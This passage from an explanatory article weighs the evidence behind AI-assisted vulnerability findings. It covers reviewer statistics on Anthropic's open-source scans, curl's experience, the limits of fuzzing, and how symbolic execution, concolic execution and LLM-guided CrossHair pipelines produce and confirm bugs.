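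Running the program also can't show what its developers intended. Some of *FuzzAgent*'s false positives were disagreements with maintainers about policy. For instance, a maintainer may expect callers to check their own arguments and see no reason for the library to check them again. If nobody has written that rule down, there is no record of it for an LLM or a sanitizer to check against.

### What reviewers made of Anthropic's findings

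Anthropic's scans of open-source software provide the largest published record of people checking an AI system's findings. By 2 November 2026, its models had produced 37,966 candidates, according to the company's public dashboard (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate as any distinct crash or suspected vulnerability before anyone has assessed it. Outside security firms hired by Anthropic had reviewed 6,376 of them, reproducing each issue, and judged 6,009 (94.2%) to be real.

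This rate is impressive, but "real" here includes bugs that somebody had already reported and bugs that the maintainers are unlikely to fix, for instance because attackers can't normally reach the code. The firms had also seen only 17% of the candidates, and Anthropic prioritizes the ones that look most serious, so the 94% rate may not hold for the remaining 31,590.

Maintainers had received 5,087 reports, of which 3,225 came directly from Anthropic without the same outside check. According to the dashboard, these direct reports may contain false positives. Maintainers had patched 629 of the reported vulnerabilities. Anthropic considers the number of patches a more reliable measure than the share judged real, although it lags because patches take time.

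About five months into the project, a security researcher reviewed Anthropic's published list of findings in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026). He counted 247 that Anthropic had withdrawn or marked as duplicates and only 202 that maintainers had fixed, and he questioned the 91.4% true-positive rate that Anthropic gave at the time. His count doesn't show that the rate was wrong, because Anthropic also withdraws an entry when it edits the details and relists the finding, and a duplicate is still a real bug. But duplicates do inflate the totals, and in November Anthropic lowered three of its totals after discovering that many reported findings duplicated others on its list.

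Reviewers agreed less often with the severity ratings. Carlini and colleagues reported that contractors gave exactly the same rating as Claude to 89% of the 198 reports they had reviewed by April. But Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws*, described a larger sample from May. Reviewers had by then checked 1,752 findings that the model rated high or critical, and judged 90.6% to be real but only 62.4% to be of high or critical severity. They therefore rated roughly three in ten of the real findings below high severity.

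Maintainers were even stricter. Garrity looked at findings that both Claude and a maintainer had rated, and found that Claude put 91.5% of them in the top two categories, while maintainers put 51.3% there. These three comparisons cover different findings, so they don't measure a decline over time. Maintainers also rate only some of the reports they receive, but they know how people use their software, which a crash can't show.

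### The findings in curl

In May 2026, Daniel Stenberg received a report of five "confirmed" vulnerabilities in his project, curl, from a Mythos Preview scan of 178,000 lines of code. According to Stenberg's *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), curl's security team spent several hours on the list and accepted one as a low-severity vulnerability. A second was an ordinary bug. The other three were false positives, because they described shortcomings that curl's documentation already mentions.

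According to the scan's notes, "confirmed" meant only that the model had reread the source code for each of the five findings. Five findings in one heavily tested program are too few to estimate an error rate. Stenberg praised the report's roughly twenty other bugs, which included barely any false positives, and he considers AI tools much better at finding flaws than older code analysers.

A reproducer doesn't settle whether a bug is a vulnerability. The 45 reports from Anthropic's scanning service included reproducers, yet most turned out to describe ordinary bugs. Stenberg considers the reports high in quality but "way too eager" to call bugs vulnerabilities. Part of the disagreement arose because curl had recently raised its threshold for low-severity vulnerabilities. A reproducer can't show that change, since the program behaves the same way before and after it.

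### When nothing crashes

A long period of testing without a crash doesn't prove that a program is safe, because each run covers only one input. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier study in which fuzzers took a median of 324 days to reveal vulnerabilities in OSS-Fuzz projects. Mythos Preview found a 16-year-old vulnerability in FFmpeg, a video library that is among the most heavily fuzzed programs in the world.

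Measuring how much of the code the tests reach is only a limited guide to whether they would find a flaw. Opus 4.6 found a flaw in CGIF, a library for GIF images, that only a very specific sequence of operations triggers. Carlini and colleagues pointed out in February that tests could execute every line and take every branch without triggering it. A fuzzer can also get stuck. Zhang and colleagues describe a harness for a PDF library in which one easily triggered timeout kept recurring and stopped the fuzzer from reaching deeper bugs, so hours of further fuzzing would have revealed little about the rest of the code.

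The other limit is the oracle. One of the planted faults in the AI Cyber Challenge was an integer overflow, in which a calculation produces a number too large for the space reserved for it. AddressSanitizer doesn't check for integer overflows, but another sanitizer, UBSan, does. Several teams included UBSan, but only Trail of Bits handled the fault correctly.

Many faults don't trigger any sanitizer. Developers have fuzzed curl for years, yet its October release alone fixed 22 vulnerabilities, according to Stenberg's *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (2026). By November the project had confirmed 81 for the year. Stenberg estimates that a memory-safe language, one that prevents most memory errors by design, would probably have avoided only 14 of them. AddressSanitizer looks for memory errors, so it would have helped little with most of the other 67.

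A proof over the same harness could cover inputs that nobody ran, but it too would find only the kinds of fault it checks for. One of the flaws Mythos Preview found, in the cryptography library wolfSSL, could have let an attacker forge the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. A program that accepts a forged certificate keeps running normally, so a tester who watches only for crashes will record a pass.

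## Symbolic execution: what a solver's answer shows

Symbolic execution can find a fault that only a few inputs trigger, because a solver searches for those inputs directly. But the answer is only as reliable as the formula the solver receives, and different formulas for the same line of code can lead to opposite answers.

### A length check that accepts four wrong values

Suppose a program stores each incoming message in a 64-byte buffer. A message has a 4-byte header followed by `len` bytes of data, and the sender supplies `len` as a 32-bit number that can't be negative. Before copying anything, the program checks that `len + 4` is at most 64. The check looks right, because a message fits if `len` is at most 60.

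A symbolic execution tool would analyse the check like this:

1. It sets `len` to a symbol, L, which can stand for any 32-bit value.
2. It runs the program on L, so the sum becomes the expression L + 4.
3. At the check, L + 4 could be at most 64 or more than 64, so the tool splits the run in two. The path on which the program accepts the message has the path condition L + 4 ≤ 64.
4. On that path the program copies L bytes into the 60 that remain after the header. The tool asks the solver whether any L satisfies the path condition and is also greater than 60.
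5. If such a value exists, the solver returns one as a counterexample.

In 32-bit arithmetic, the query in step 4 is:

(L + 4) mod 2^32 ≤ 64 and L > 60

The sum is taken mod 2^32 because the largest 32-bit number is 2^32 − 1, so a sum that reaches 2^32 wraps round to 0. If L is 2^32 − 4, the sum is 0 and the program accepts the message. The next three values of L give sums of 1, 2 and 3. These four values, from 4,294,967,292 to 4,294,967,295, are the only ones above 60 that pass the check, and for each one the program tries to copy about four gigabytes into the buffer.

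A uniformly random test has a 4 in 2^32 chance of hitting one of them, or about one in a billion, while the solver returns one directly. At a million tests a second, random testing would take 18 minutes on average to find one. If `len` were a 64-bit number, finding the same fault would take about 146,000 years, but the solver's task would hardly change.

A good tester doesn't need a solver to find this bug, though. Testers routinely try values at the edges of a range, such as 0, 60, 61 and the largest possible number, and the largest possible number is one of the four values that make the sum wrap round. Solvers are more useful when the dangerous value depends on several earlier calculations and can't be guessed from the variable's type. The bug is also simple to fix, because comparing `len` with 60 directly removes the sum.

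Now suppose the tool models integers as unbounded, as the proof of King's power procedure did. The "mod 2^32" disappears from the query, L + 4 ≤ 64 implies L ≤ 60, and the solver correctly answers that no such input exists, even though the program still has the fault. CrossHair, the tool that Granberry and colleagues used, rightly models Python's integers as unbounded because they grow as large as necessary. The same choice would hide the fault in a C program with 32-bit lengths.

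### Satisfiable, unsatisfiable and unknown

"Satisfiable" means some input violates the specification in the tool's model of the program. Somebody still has to run the program on that input, because the model may leave something out. For example, an earlier part of the program might reject every message longer than 1,000 bytes. If the tool starts its analysis at the length check, the solver will still return one of the four values, although no message that long reaches the check.

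The share of counterexamples that fail to reproduce depends on the setup, but it can be large. In *Guiding Symbolic Execution with Static Analysis and LLMs for Vulnerability Discovery*, Shafiuzzaman, Desai and colleagues (2026) applied KLEE, a symbolic execution tool for C and C++, to suspicious places in ten open-source projects. For each place, an LLM wrote a harness and replaced much of the surrounding code with simple stand-ins. KLEE reported 1,345 violations. When the researchers ran the projects' unmodified code on KLEE's inputs with AddressSanitizer, 421 of them (31%) caused a crash, at 379 distinct places.

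Of the other 924, the researchers traced 19 to crashes in the LLM's own stand-ins and classed 905 as inconclusive, some of which may be real faults. In the database program SQLite, none of KLEE's 12 counterexamples reproduced, because the raw bytes KLEE produced couldn't recreate a valid open database. But a coding agent in the same study triggered one of these faults another way. A failed reproduction therefore leaves open whether the fault is real.

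The 421 crashes also call for some caution, because those runs used the harness too, and it calls functions deep inside a project and supplies their data itself. In the paper's worked example, the harness creates a 16-byte buffer and has KLEE assume that the program copies more than 16 bytes into it. KLEE then reports a bad write. In the run on the real code, AddressSanitizer reported a bad read some 400 lines earlier in the same file, and the paper counts the finding as confirmed. That crash was real, but it wasn't the one KLEE predicted, and it doesn't show that the rest of the program could ever produce the data the harness supplied.

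"Unsatisfiable" means that no input that follows that path violates the specification, provided the model is right. It doesn't cover any other path. An "unsatisfiable" answer is also harder to check than a "satisfiable" one. If a "satisfiable" answer is wrong, the counterexample fails to reproduce and somebody can investigate. An "unsatisfiable" answer comes with no input to run, so a mistake like the unbounded integers above can go unnoticed.

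An answer of "unknown", or a timeout, doesn't show whether the query is satisfiable. People can easily mistake it for a pass, because a tool that fails to resolve most of its queries also reports few violations. Anyone who cites a result with no violations should say how many queries the solver resolved.

If a tool follows every path to its end and gets "unsatisfiable" each time, the result covers all inputs and is close to a proof. This is feasible for the length check, which has only two paths, but seldom for real code. CrossHair explored only 3.6% of Granberry and colleagues' functions exhaustively. They call even an exhaustive search "strong evidence, but not a proof", because their tool limited the data it considered and relied on an LLM's model of the database.

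### The 1,055 "formally proven" flaws

In *Broken by Default*, Blain and Noiseux (2026), the founders of a security company, make a much stronger claim for a "satisfiable" result. They had seven LLMs write 3,500 pieces of code in response to 500 security-related prompts, and their tool reported at least one vulnerability in 55.8% of the pieces. They describe 1,055 of the findings as formally proven exploitable because the SMT solver Z3 returned a value for each one.

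To see what Z3 proved, you have to look at the formula. The tool first searches the code for risky patterns, such as a request for enough memory to hold n items of k bytes each with no check on n. If n × k wraps round, the program gets a block that is much too small and may write past its end. The only formula that the paper spells out asks whether some 32-bit n satisfies:

(n × k) mod 2^32 < n

This formula has no path condition, so it leaves out where n comes from and what the program has already checked about it. It is satisfiable for every k from 2 upwards, because when n is 2^32 − 1, the largest 32-bit number, the product wraps round to 2^32 − k, which is less than n. Z3 would therefore give the same answer for a program that takes n from an attacker and for one in which n never exceeds ten. Any distinction between safe and unsafe code has to come from the pattern matching, and for these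 findings the solver adds no information about the particular program.

The formula also assumes 32-bit arithmetic, but C uses 64-bit numbers for memory sizes on most current computers. With the paper's example value of n = 2^30 + 1 and 4-byte items, the requested size wraps round to 4 bytes in 32-bit arithmetic. In 64-bit arithmetic, the program correctly requests 4,294,967,300 bytes, and the operating system either supplies them or refuses.

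Blain and Noiseux tested seven findings they selected as representative and confirmed six. Four were memory faults that AddressSanitizer reported, one of which was a request for too much memory rather than an access outside a block. The other two were a weak password hash, which they reversed with a precomputed table, and a flaw that let an attacker insert commands into a database query. Python blocked the seventh. Only the four memory faults can have been crashes under AddressSanitizer, although the abstract describes all six that way. Seven hand-picked cases can't show how many of the 1,055 findings would reproduce.

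The paper also reports that six established analysis tools missed 88 of 90 solver-backed findings from an earlier round. These count as misses only if the findings are real bugs, and a tool is right to ignore an unchecked multiplication when n is always small. Also, 22 of the 90 findings were in Python, whose ordinary integers don't wrap around, and the paper doesn't give the formula it used for them.

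The study gives good evidence that LLMs often leave out a check that careful C programmers include, and its advice to run sanitizers on AI-written code is sensible. But to support the word "exploitable", the formula would have to include the path condition and the correct size of the numbers, and someone would then have to run the generated program on the resulting values.

### Why tools rarely explore every path

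A formula with the full path condition covers only one path, and most programs have far too many paths to check one by one. *Concolic Execution* (2026), a set of University of Maryland lecture slides, lists the eight paths through a short function with three independent if statements. Each further independent branch doubles the number, so n branches give 2^n paths, and thirty give more than a billion. Researchers call this path explosion. Related branches add fewer paths, since a number that fails the test "greater than 1" can't pass "greater than 5", but the tool has to call the solver to rule out the impossible path.

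Loops add still more paths, since each possible number of iterations is a separate path, as in King's power procedure. If the program above copies its message one byte at a time, the valid lengths alone give 61 paths. Feng, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Simulate Symbolic Execution Output Like KLEE?*, ran KLEE on 100 C programs that averaged about 16 lines, and one 15-line program produced 1,002 paths.

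Some paths also lead to constraints that a solver can't handle. In *Agentic Concolic Execution*, Luo, Zhao and colleagues describe a 28-line program that reads two decimal numbers and fails if at most 20 floating-point numbers lie between them. It counts them in a loop, which runs 84 times for the inputs 1.00 and 1.00001. The path condition grows with every iteration, and each floating-point value expands into 32 bits. Ordinary KLEE doesn't support such constraints adequately, and a specialised version that can find the bug took more than ten months to develop.

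To save time, some tools drop constraints or use a solver that doesn't always find an answer. If a tool drops part of a path condition, the solver may return an input that doesn't send the program down that path. Running the program on that input will expose the error, but the tool may have missed a valid input.

The last obstacle is the environment model. If a stand-in for a database always returns the same row, the tool explores only what the program does with that row. If the stand-in can return anything at all, the tool raises many more false alarms. As a compromise, Granberry and colleagues let the stand-in return any row that satisfies the database's rules. Someone has to decide what the stand-in may return for every external system, and a solver cannot check whether that decision was a good one.

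### Concolic execution

Concolic (concrete and symbolic) execution avoids some of these problems by running the program on a real input while recording the path condition. *Enhancing Dynamic Symbolic Execution by Automatically Learning Search Heuristics* (2019) describes the procedure as a loop. The tool runs the program, collects the path condition, negates one branch and uses an SMT solver to look for an input that satisfies the new condition. It repeats these steps with each new input until its time runs out.

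For the length check, the tool might start with `len` = 10, which the program accepts. The tool then queries the solver for a value that makes the sum greater than 64. The solver might return 61, which the program rejects. These two runs cover both branches, but neither triggers the fault. To find it, the tool must also check, as in step 4 above, whether any accepted value is greater than 60.

Values from an actual run help most where the solver is weak. Suppose a program continues only if x equals h(y), where h is a scrambling function that no solver can reverse. A purely symbolic tool cannot solve this condition, but a concolic tool that has just run the program with y = 7 has the actual result of h(7), say 1,913. It can keep y at 7 and set x to 1,913, and the program continues. The same method works for calls to the operating system or to a library without source code, since the tool can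 use the value the call returned.

The drawback is that the tool now considers only y = 7. If the program fails further on when y is 8, the search will miss that failure, and an "unsatisfiable" answer applies only to inputs with y = 7. In the floating-point example, Luo and colleagues note that fixing values this way can even make the constraints impossible to satisfy.

DART, presented in 2005, was an early tool of this kind. It ran each input to the end before choosing the next path. S2E also starts with a real input, called a seed, but keeps other paths open as it runs. According to S2E's *Analyzing large programs using concolic execution*, the tool finishes the seed's path before picking another. This lets the program run to completion without the tool getting stuck exploring other paths.

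Two other influential symbolic execution tools are KLEE and angr. KLEE, from 2008, works on an intermediate form of code that compilers produce from C and C++. It tracks many paths at once and writes out a concrete input for each path it explores, so a tester can replay any failure. Researchers at the University of California, Santa Barbara developed angr, which analyses compiled programs. It doesn't need their source code, so it is useful for checking claims about commercial software or the programs inside devices.

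Tracking constraints makes a program run much more slowly. Testers of large programs therefore often combine concolic execution with fuzzing, as *SAVIOR* (2019) explains. The fuzzer explores most of the code quickly, and the concolic tool handles only the branches that the fuzzer can't get past, such as a check for one exact 32-bit value.

### Language models as guides

No tool can follow every path, so the order in which it tries them matters. In *Directed Symbolic Execution for Vulnerability Discovery* (Chen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), an LLM first reads the code and marks the lines that look risky. KLEE then prioritizes paths that lead towards those lines, and it leaves a loop early if the LLM has marked nothing inside it. The researchers replayed the resulting inputs on programs compiled with sanitizers, so a line the LLM wrongly marked could waste time but couldn't count as a finding.

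In five ten-hour runs on each of 11 programs, the guided search found 87 distinct violations, a small improvement over the 81 found by KLEE's random-path strategy, which needs no LLM. Among the five best strategies, only the guided search found seven of the violations, and only a plain depth-first search, which keeps following the newest path, found another six. In one program, the guided search moved on from a recursive section that the LLM hadn't marked, while the depth-first search kept going. The LLM was DeepSeek-Coder-33B, an old and fairly small model, so a current one might choose better.

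LLMs can also help with constraints that defeat the solver. Bouras and Mechtaev (2026), in *Defusing Logic Bombs in Symbolic Execution with LLM-Generated Ghost Code*, give an example from a mathematical library. The program calculates the sine and cosine of x, and the target branch requires their product to be negative. An earlier check requires x to be at least 2 or at most −2. Their system solves this in stages:

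- It replaces the sine and cosine with two free variables, and the solver suggests 10 and −1. Their product is negative, although no sine can be 10.
- An LLM has written a small program that works backwards from a sine and cosine to x. For 10 and −1, the closest it can get is x ≈ 1.67.
- This violates the earlier check, so a solver looks for the nearest value that satisfies it and returns x = 2.
- The system calculates the real sine and cosine of 2, about 0.909 and −0.416. Their product is negative, and a run of the original program confirms that x = 2 reaches the branch.

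Two of the intermediate answers were wrong, but the final one is still reliable because it is checked against the original program. Bouras and Mechtaev argue that mistakes in the LLM's code therefore can't make the results unsound. This holds for the inputs that the system reports, but the system can still miss bugs, because a poor approximation from the LLM may lead the search away from an input that would expose one. Their system covered 28.5% to 115.2% more code than the strongest conventional tool, depending on the set of programs.

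Luo and colleagues go further and let LLM agents do most of the symbolic execution. One agent reads a record of a run, picks a branch that the program hasn't taken and describes the constraints an input must meet to reach it, in English, code or a formula. Another agent looks for such an input and may write Python or call Z3 to find it. For the floating-point program, the constraint becomes a sentence about how many numbers may lie between the two inputs, and a few lines of Python produce a suitable pair. The agents can also change the program's environment. To test what a calculator program does when it runs out of memory, they built a replacement memory allocator that fails on purpose.

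This system used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. On eight C and C++ programs, it covered on average 233% more branches than KLEE and 81% more than AFL++, a popular fuzzer. It found 11 previously unknown bugs in these programs and in others that mix several languages. The researchers confirmed each bug by running the program, and developers had confirmed or fixed nine of them. But the system missed a bug that a variant of KLEE found, because it reached the faulty code without producing the values that trigger the fault.

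The agent that looks for inputs can also conclude that none exists, but running the program can't confirm that. Unless Z3 derived the conclusion from a correct formula, it is only a learned system's unproven output. Skipping the branch is a reasonable way to save time, but nobody should record it as clear.

The same problem arises if an LLM imitates the whole tool. Feng and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 80 programs with KLEE's output for each, then asked it to predict the output for 20 others. It got the number of paths right for four of them. For the 15-line program with 1,002 paths, it predicted 12. GPT-4o is now old, and a current model would probably do better. But however accurate the imitation becomes, a reader who sees 12 plausible paths can't tell that 990 are missing without running KLEE, which today's agents can do themselves.

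## Using a model, a solver and a test together

An agent that can run a symbolic execution tool can also prepare the code for it. In November 2026, Granberry and colleagues described a pipeline in which LLM agents write contracts and an environment model, CrossHair searches for inputs that violate the contracts, and tests on the real application confirm the results. They ran it on 11 open-source Python web applications, totalling about 1.16 million lines of code, with Claude Opus 5.5 as the LLM. Their summary of the design, that the LLM proposes, the solver checks and concrete execution confirms, understates the LLM's role, because the LLM also spotted most of the bugs and decided which of CrossHair's findings were false alarms.

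### From a function to a confirmed bug

The paper's running example is a function from an imaginary shop. It looks up an order in the database and returns what the customer owes after a discount. If the discount is larger than the subtotal, the function returns a negative balance.

First, agents build the environment model. CrossHair can't follow a query into a database, so an agent reads the application's data definitions and writes a stand-in for the query. The stand-in returns an order whose subtotal and discount are unknowns, limited only by the rules the agent found, such as a ban on negative amounts. Many functions also take a database-backed object as an argument, and CrossHair usually can't construct one. The pipeline supplies an empty object instead and fills each field with an unknown when the program first reads it. Scripts check that everything the agents write compiles and loads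 in CrossHair, and an agent has up to two attempts to fix anything that fails.

Next, an agent writes a contract for each function. The contract should describe what the function is meant to do, which may differ from what it does, so the agent also looks at the documentation, the names and how other code uses the result. For the shop function, the contract might require a balance of zero or more. The agent also notes any function that already looks faulty.

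In the third stage, which needs no LLM, CrossHair runs each function on symbolic inputs. According to CrossHair's *How Does It Work?*, the tool picks a branch at random whenever the solver finds that both are possible, and remembers its choices so that later runs can take other paths. It normally has 30 seconds to check each condition in a contract. For the shop function, it might report a subtotal of 50 and a discount of 60, which give a balance of −10.

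This could still be a false alarm, since the shop may reject such discounts before it saves an order. In the fourth stage, a separate agent audits each finding. It reads the code, the contract and the record of the failure, and decides whether the fault is in the application, the contract or the environment model. It also audits the functions that looked faulty during contract writing.

Last, an agent writes tests for the bugs that pass the audit. A unit test calls the function directly in the real application, without any stand-ins. If it reproduces the bug, an end-to-end test checks whether the same failure can be triggered through a public entry point, such as a web request, with a real database behind it. The shop's unit test could create an order with an oversized discount and request the balance. The end-to-end test would need to place that order through the website, and it would not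 reproduce the bug if the checkout page refused the discount.

### How much of the code CrossHair could run

The team took up to 800 functions from each application, ranked by a risk score, and another 800 from the chat program Zulip, for a total of 5,406. CrossHair could execute 243 of them (4.5%) without any preparation, 1,595 (29.5%) with only the start-up code that each project's tests use, and 4,394 (81%) with the full synthesized environment.

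A developer could write the start-up code once per project, so the rise from 29.5% to 81% is the better measure of what the agents added. But Granberry and colleagues point out that a developer might write better start-up code by hand than the code they used, and their experiment doesn't show which part of the synthesized environment made the difference.

A function counted as executed if CrossHair checked its contract on at least one path or found a violation. Most searches stopped well short of covering everything:

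| Result | Share of functions | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| CrossHair explored every path and found no violation | 3.6% | Strong evidence that the function meets its contract, if the environment model is right |
| CrossHair checked at least 25 paths and found no violation | 28.6% | Those paths meet the contract in the model, but an unknown number remain |
| CrossHair checked 1 to 24 paths and found no violation | 10.0% | The same, usually with fewer paths behind it |
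| CrossHair found a violation | 39.1% | A candidate bug that needs a further check |
| CrossHair couldn't check any path | 18.7% | Nothing about the function |

Path explosion stopped some searches early. In others, the solver couldn't handle dates, complicated text patterns or scrambled values, so CrossHair used actual values instead. CrossHair's *Limitations* warns that the absence of a counterexample doesn't guarantee that a property holds. Apart from the 3.6%, these results are closer to a good set of tests than to a proof.

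### What happened to the 2,113 refuted functions

CrossHair refuted 2,113 functions, meaning it found an input to each that broke a contract or caused an unexpected exception. A script discarded 562 of these refutations as artefacts of the tool. The audit classed 1,281 as false alarms, and another 29 were failures entirely inside installed libraries. The audit classed the remaining 241, about one in nine of all refutations, as real bugs in the application.

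Some of the false alarms occurred because the environment model keeps repeated queries in one run consistent but doesn't otherwise track what the database contains. It can therefore produce combinations of values that the real database never would. In other cases, the application would have rejected the input earlier, or an unknown had reached code that could only handle an actual value.

The 241 functions are those CrossHair was analysing when it found a failure. The fault may lie in a function they call, and two of them may share the same fault. Counting by where the fault lies, the audit found 226 functions with a bug, and tests reproduced 221 of those bugs. The tests therefore removed only five of CrossHair's findings, after the audit had removed more than a thousand.

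This makes the audit, a learned system's judgement, a weak point in the design. A test will usually fail if the audit wrongly accepted the finding, but agents write tests only for accepted findings, so nothing exposes a wrong rejection. Some of the 1,281 could be real bugs. When Galea Curmi and Wilde had models review their own findings, the models discarded about one in ten of the confirmed ones.

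CrossHair accounted for only 221 of the 1,050 bugs that the pipeline reproduced. The agents flagged the other 829 by reading the code while writing contracts. The audit accepted 98% of the functions the agents flagged, compared with 14% of those CrossHair flagged. But the agents flag only functions they have already judged faulty, and the auditor is the same model, so high agreement is expected. The tests are much better evidence for these 829 bugs than the auditor's approval.

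The audit rated 689 of the 1,050 bugs as low in severity, which meant that checks elsewhere in the application covered them. It rated 321 as medium, 39 as high and one as critical. No human checked these ratings during the run.

### Unit tests and end-to-end tests

All 1,050 bugs reproduced in a unit test, and 920 of them (88%) also reproduced end to end. One of the paper's authors reviewed 100 bugs without knowing which method had found them. Half came from the pipeline and half from a baseline in which the same model only read the code. The reviewer accepted as real 82% of the bugs that had reproduced end to end, but just four of the 18 that had reproduced only in a unit test.

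With only eighteen cases, the underlying share could plausibly lie anywhere between 6% and 48%, but even 48% is far below 82%. The gap probably arises because a unit test, like a fuzzing harness, can pass a function values that the application never would. The reviewer's standard also explains part of the gap, because one common reason for rejecting a bug was that nobody could reach it in practice.

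The reviewer still rejected 18% of the bugs that had passed an end-to-end test. A web page may block an input that the application accepts when a program sends it directly, so the test succeeds even though ordinary users can't cause the failure. In other cases, the developers probably intended the behaviour.

Overall, the reviewer judged 72% of the pipeline's sampled bugs to be real, which would correspond to roughly 750 of the 1,050. Granberry and colleagues had a single reviewer, who couldn't see which method had found each bug but knew both methods well. Another reviewer might have reached a different figure. In *Agentic Property-Based Testing* (Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues, 2025), two team members independently scored 50 bug reports from an AI agent, and their agreement before discussing their differences was 0.31 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

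No maintainer has reviewed the team's reports. The team compared 45 high-ranked bugs with newer versions of the applications and found that maintainers had independently fixed 22, which gives the reports some outside support. But these were among the most serious bugs, so the fixes don't show whether the hundreds of minor ones are real.

*Agentic Model Checking* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a related project that went further in getting outsiders' opinions. The project divides the work in much the same way for C and Rust, with a bounded model checker in place of CrossHair. Its system traces each counterexample back through the functions that call the faulty one to check whether they could supply the dangerous values. An agent then writes a program that starts at the top of this call chain, so that a single run has to pass through all of it.

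Even a failure reproduced this way may be unrealistic. The test program might skip a step that always happens when the real system starts, or assume a state that the hardware can't be in. Another agent therefore checks whether each failure could happen in the real system. On an operating system that LLMs had largely written, 43 candidates passed all the checks, and the researchers confirmed 21 of them by reading the source code. They also sent 42 fixes to the Linux developers, who had merged 14 by 23 November 2026. A merged fix is stronger evidence than a reproduced failure, because somebody who knows the code has agreed that it was wrong.

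### The same model without a solver

Granberry and colleagues' baseline used Claude Opus 5.5 on the same 1,429 files, without contracts or CrossHair. Four agents read each file, each looking for a different type of bug, and another agent tried to dismiss their findings. This simpler method found more reproduced bugs overall, 1,824 compared with the pipeline's 1,050.

The baseline's total may be somewhat too high. Both methods reported a bug in the same 738 functions, and the team tested these only with the pipeline's tests. It credited the baseline with all 738 without checking that the baseline had described the same bug in each. But each of the other 1,086 had its own test, so the baseline had more reproduced bugs even without the shared functions.

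But the baseline missed 312 of the bugs the pipeline found, including 73 of the 221 that CrossHair had found. Running both methods therefore found 17% more bugs than running the baseline alone. Of the 312 bugs, 257 reproduced end to end.

The two methods also tended to find different faults. Of the pipeline's tests, 56% showed a crash and 30% a wrong output, compared with 29% and 57% of the baseline's. CrossHair was particularly good at finding values that pass an application's checks and then cause errors, such as empty strings, missing fields and unusual characters. One function had two lines that a person or an LLM could easily think safe. They checked that a piece of text was a digit, then converted it to an integer. The function crashed on a superscript 2, because Python counts it as a digit but can't convert it.

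CrossHair found 45 bugs that both the baseline and the contract-writing agents had missed. Of these, 37 reproduced end to end, though the audit rated only nine above low severity. More than half were in functions that CrossHair could execute only with the synthesized environment, so neither the solver nor the LLM would have found them alone.

The pipeline cost at least $2,821 at standard prices, or about $2.70 per reproduced bug. The baseline cost $712, plus $925 for its tests, which comes to about 90 cents per bug. This comparison slightly favours the baseline, because the pipeline's cost already included the tests on the 738 shared functions. For someone who has already run the baseline, the pipeline's 312 additional bugs cost about $9 each, which is cheap for a serious bug but less attractive when most are minor.

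These results might not carry over to other software. The study covered popular Python applications that use one of two database libraries, and the team ran each method in only one configuration, without measuring how much results varied between runs. For C and C++, Shafiuzzaman and colleagues found the opposite. Their pipeline confirmed 379 vulnerabilities, while a Claude Opus 4.6 agent that could read and run the same projects confirmed 12.

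Several differences could explain this. The C study counted only memory errors that caused a crash, which excluded the wrong outputs that LLMs are good at spotting. It also used an older model, and its pipeline started from 87,385 warnings from a conventional analysis tool. The methods still complemented each other, because the agent found 12 vulnerabilities, 11 of which no other method found. Many of these required inputs that were meaningful for the library, which the agent could construct and the solver could not.

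### Contracts that assert too little

An agent can get a contract wrong in four ways, and CrossHair tends to report a failure in three of them. If the precondition allows inputs that the function was never meant to handle, CrossHair will find one that makes the function fail. If the postcondition demands too much, CrossHair will find an input for which correct code violates it. In both cases the auditor can trace the failure to the contract. If the precondition forbids legitimate inputs, CrossHair will report a failure when it analyses a caller that passes one.

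A bug raises no alarm if the postcondition is too weak to rule it out. In one customer-management application, a function was supposed to set the home currency's exchange rate to 1, but a typo made it write the 1 into a different field. The agent's contract required that rate to be 1, so CrossHair found a counterexample. If the contract had required only that the function finish, CrossHair would have reported nothing, because the typo doesn't cause a crash.

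A weak postcondition mainly hides wrong outputs, because CrossHair reports unexpected exceptions whatever the postcondition requires. This may be partly why it found mostly crashes. CrossHair found no violation in 2,281 functions, and nobody knows how many of them had contracts too weak to reveal a fault. Granberry and colleagues therefore treat the number of bugs they found as a lower bound and do not estimate what share of all the bugs it represents.

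Two other mistakes can go unnoticed. A precondition that forbids legitimate inputs raises an alarm only if CrossHair analyses a caller that passes them. If an agent infers a database rule that the real database doesn't enforce, the environment model will leave out rows that can occur, along with any failures they cause.

The danger is greater in a system that revises its contracts after false alarms, because each new precondition removes inputs from the search. Sun and colleagues' system does this, so it uses a solver to check that the known callers already satisfy a new precondition before accepting it. When tested on the operating system, it rejected 95 proposed revisions in 611 rounds. This check protects against failures that existing callers can cause, but code outside the project may call the function differently.

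### Concrete and symbolic evidence compared

Running code on concrete inputs can reveal new bugs as well as confirm suspected ones. In Maaz and colleagues' study, an agent wrote properties that Python functions should satisfy, and the tool Hypothesis generated inputs to test them. The failures came from running the real code, so they didn't depend on the accuracy of a solver's model. The agent produced 984 reports on 100 packages, but reviewers judged only 56% of a sample of 50 to be valid bugs, even though the sample excluded the lowest-scoring fifth of reports.

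Many of the errors were in the properties. One report was that a function for calculating the date of Easter sometimes returned a day other than Sunday. The maintainers replied that this was intended, because the function can also use an older calendar. Neither running the real code nor using a solver can correct a mistaken property.

Maaz and colleagues used an older model, and Granberry and colleagues didn't test this method, so the two studies can't show which search finds more. Granberry and colleagues' own results do allow a comparison of a solver's finding with a test of that finding:

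| | Symbolic search with CrossHair | Test on the real application |
|---|---|---|
| What one result covers | Every input that follows the path, if the solver can handle all its operations, but only in the model | One input, with the application's real code |
| Value of a reported failure | The audit traced 241 of 2,113 refutations (11%) to real bugs | The reviewer judged 82% real after an end-to-end test, and 4 of 18 after only a unit test |
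| Value of finding no failure | Strong evidence for the 3.6% of functions with every path explored, and partial evidence for another 38.6% | Little, because another input or a better test might reproduce the bug |
| Errors that raise an alarm | Impossible database rows and contracts that demand too much | Findings that exist only in the model, because the test fails to reproduce them |
| Errors that raise no alarm | Contracts that demand too little and database rules that don't exist | Behaviour that the developers intended and, in unit tests, inputs that the application would never pass on |

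## Proving that no input causes a failure

CrossHair could follow every path in only 3.6% of the functions that Granberry and colleagues gave it. A deductive proof starts from a single unspecified input, assumed only to satisfy the precondition, instead of following paths one by one. Its conclusion therefore holds for every input that satisfies the precondition.

### A proof for all 2^32 lengths

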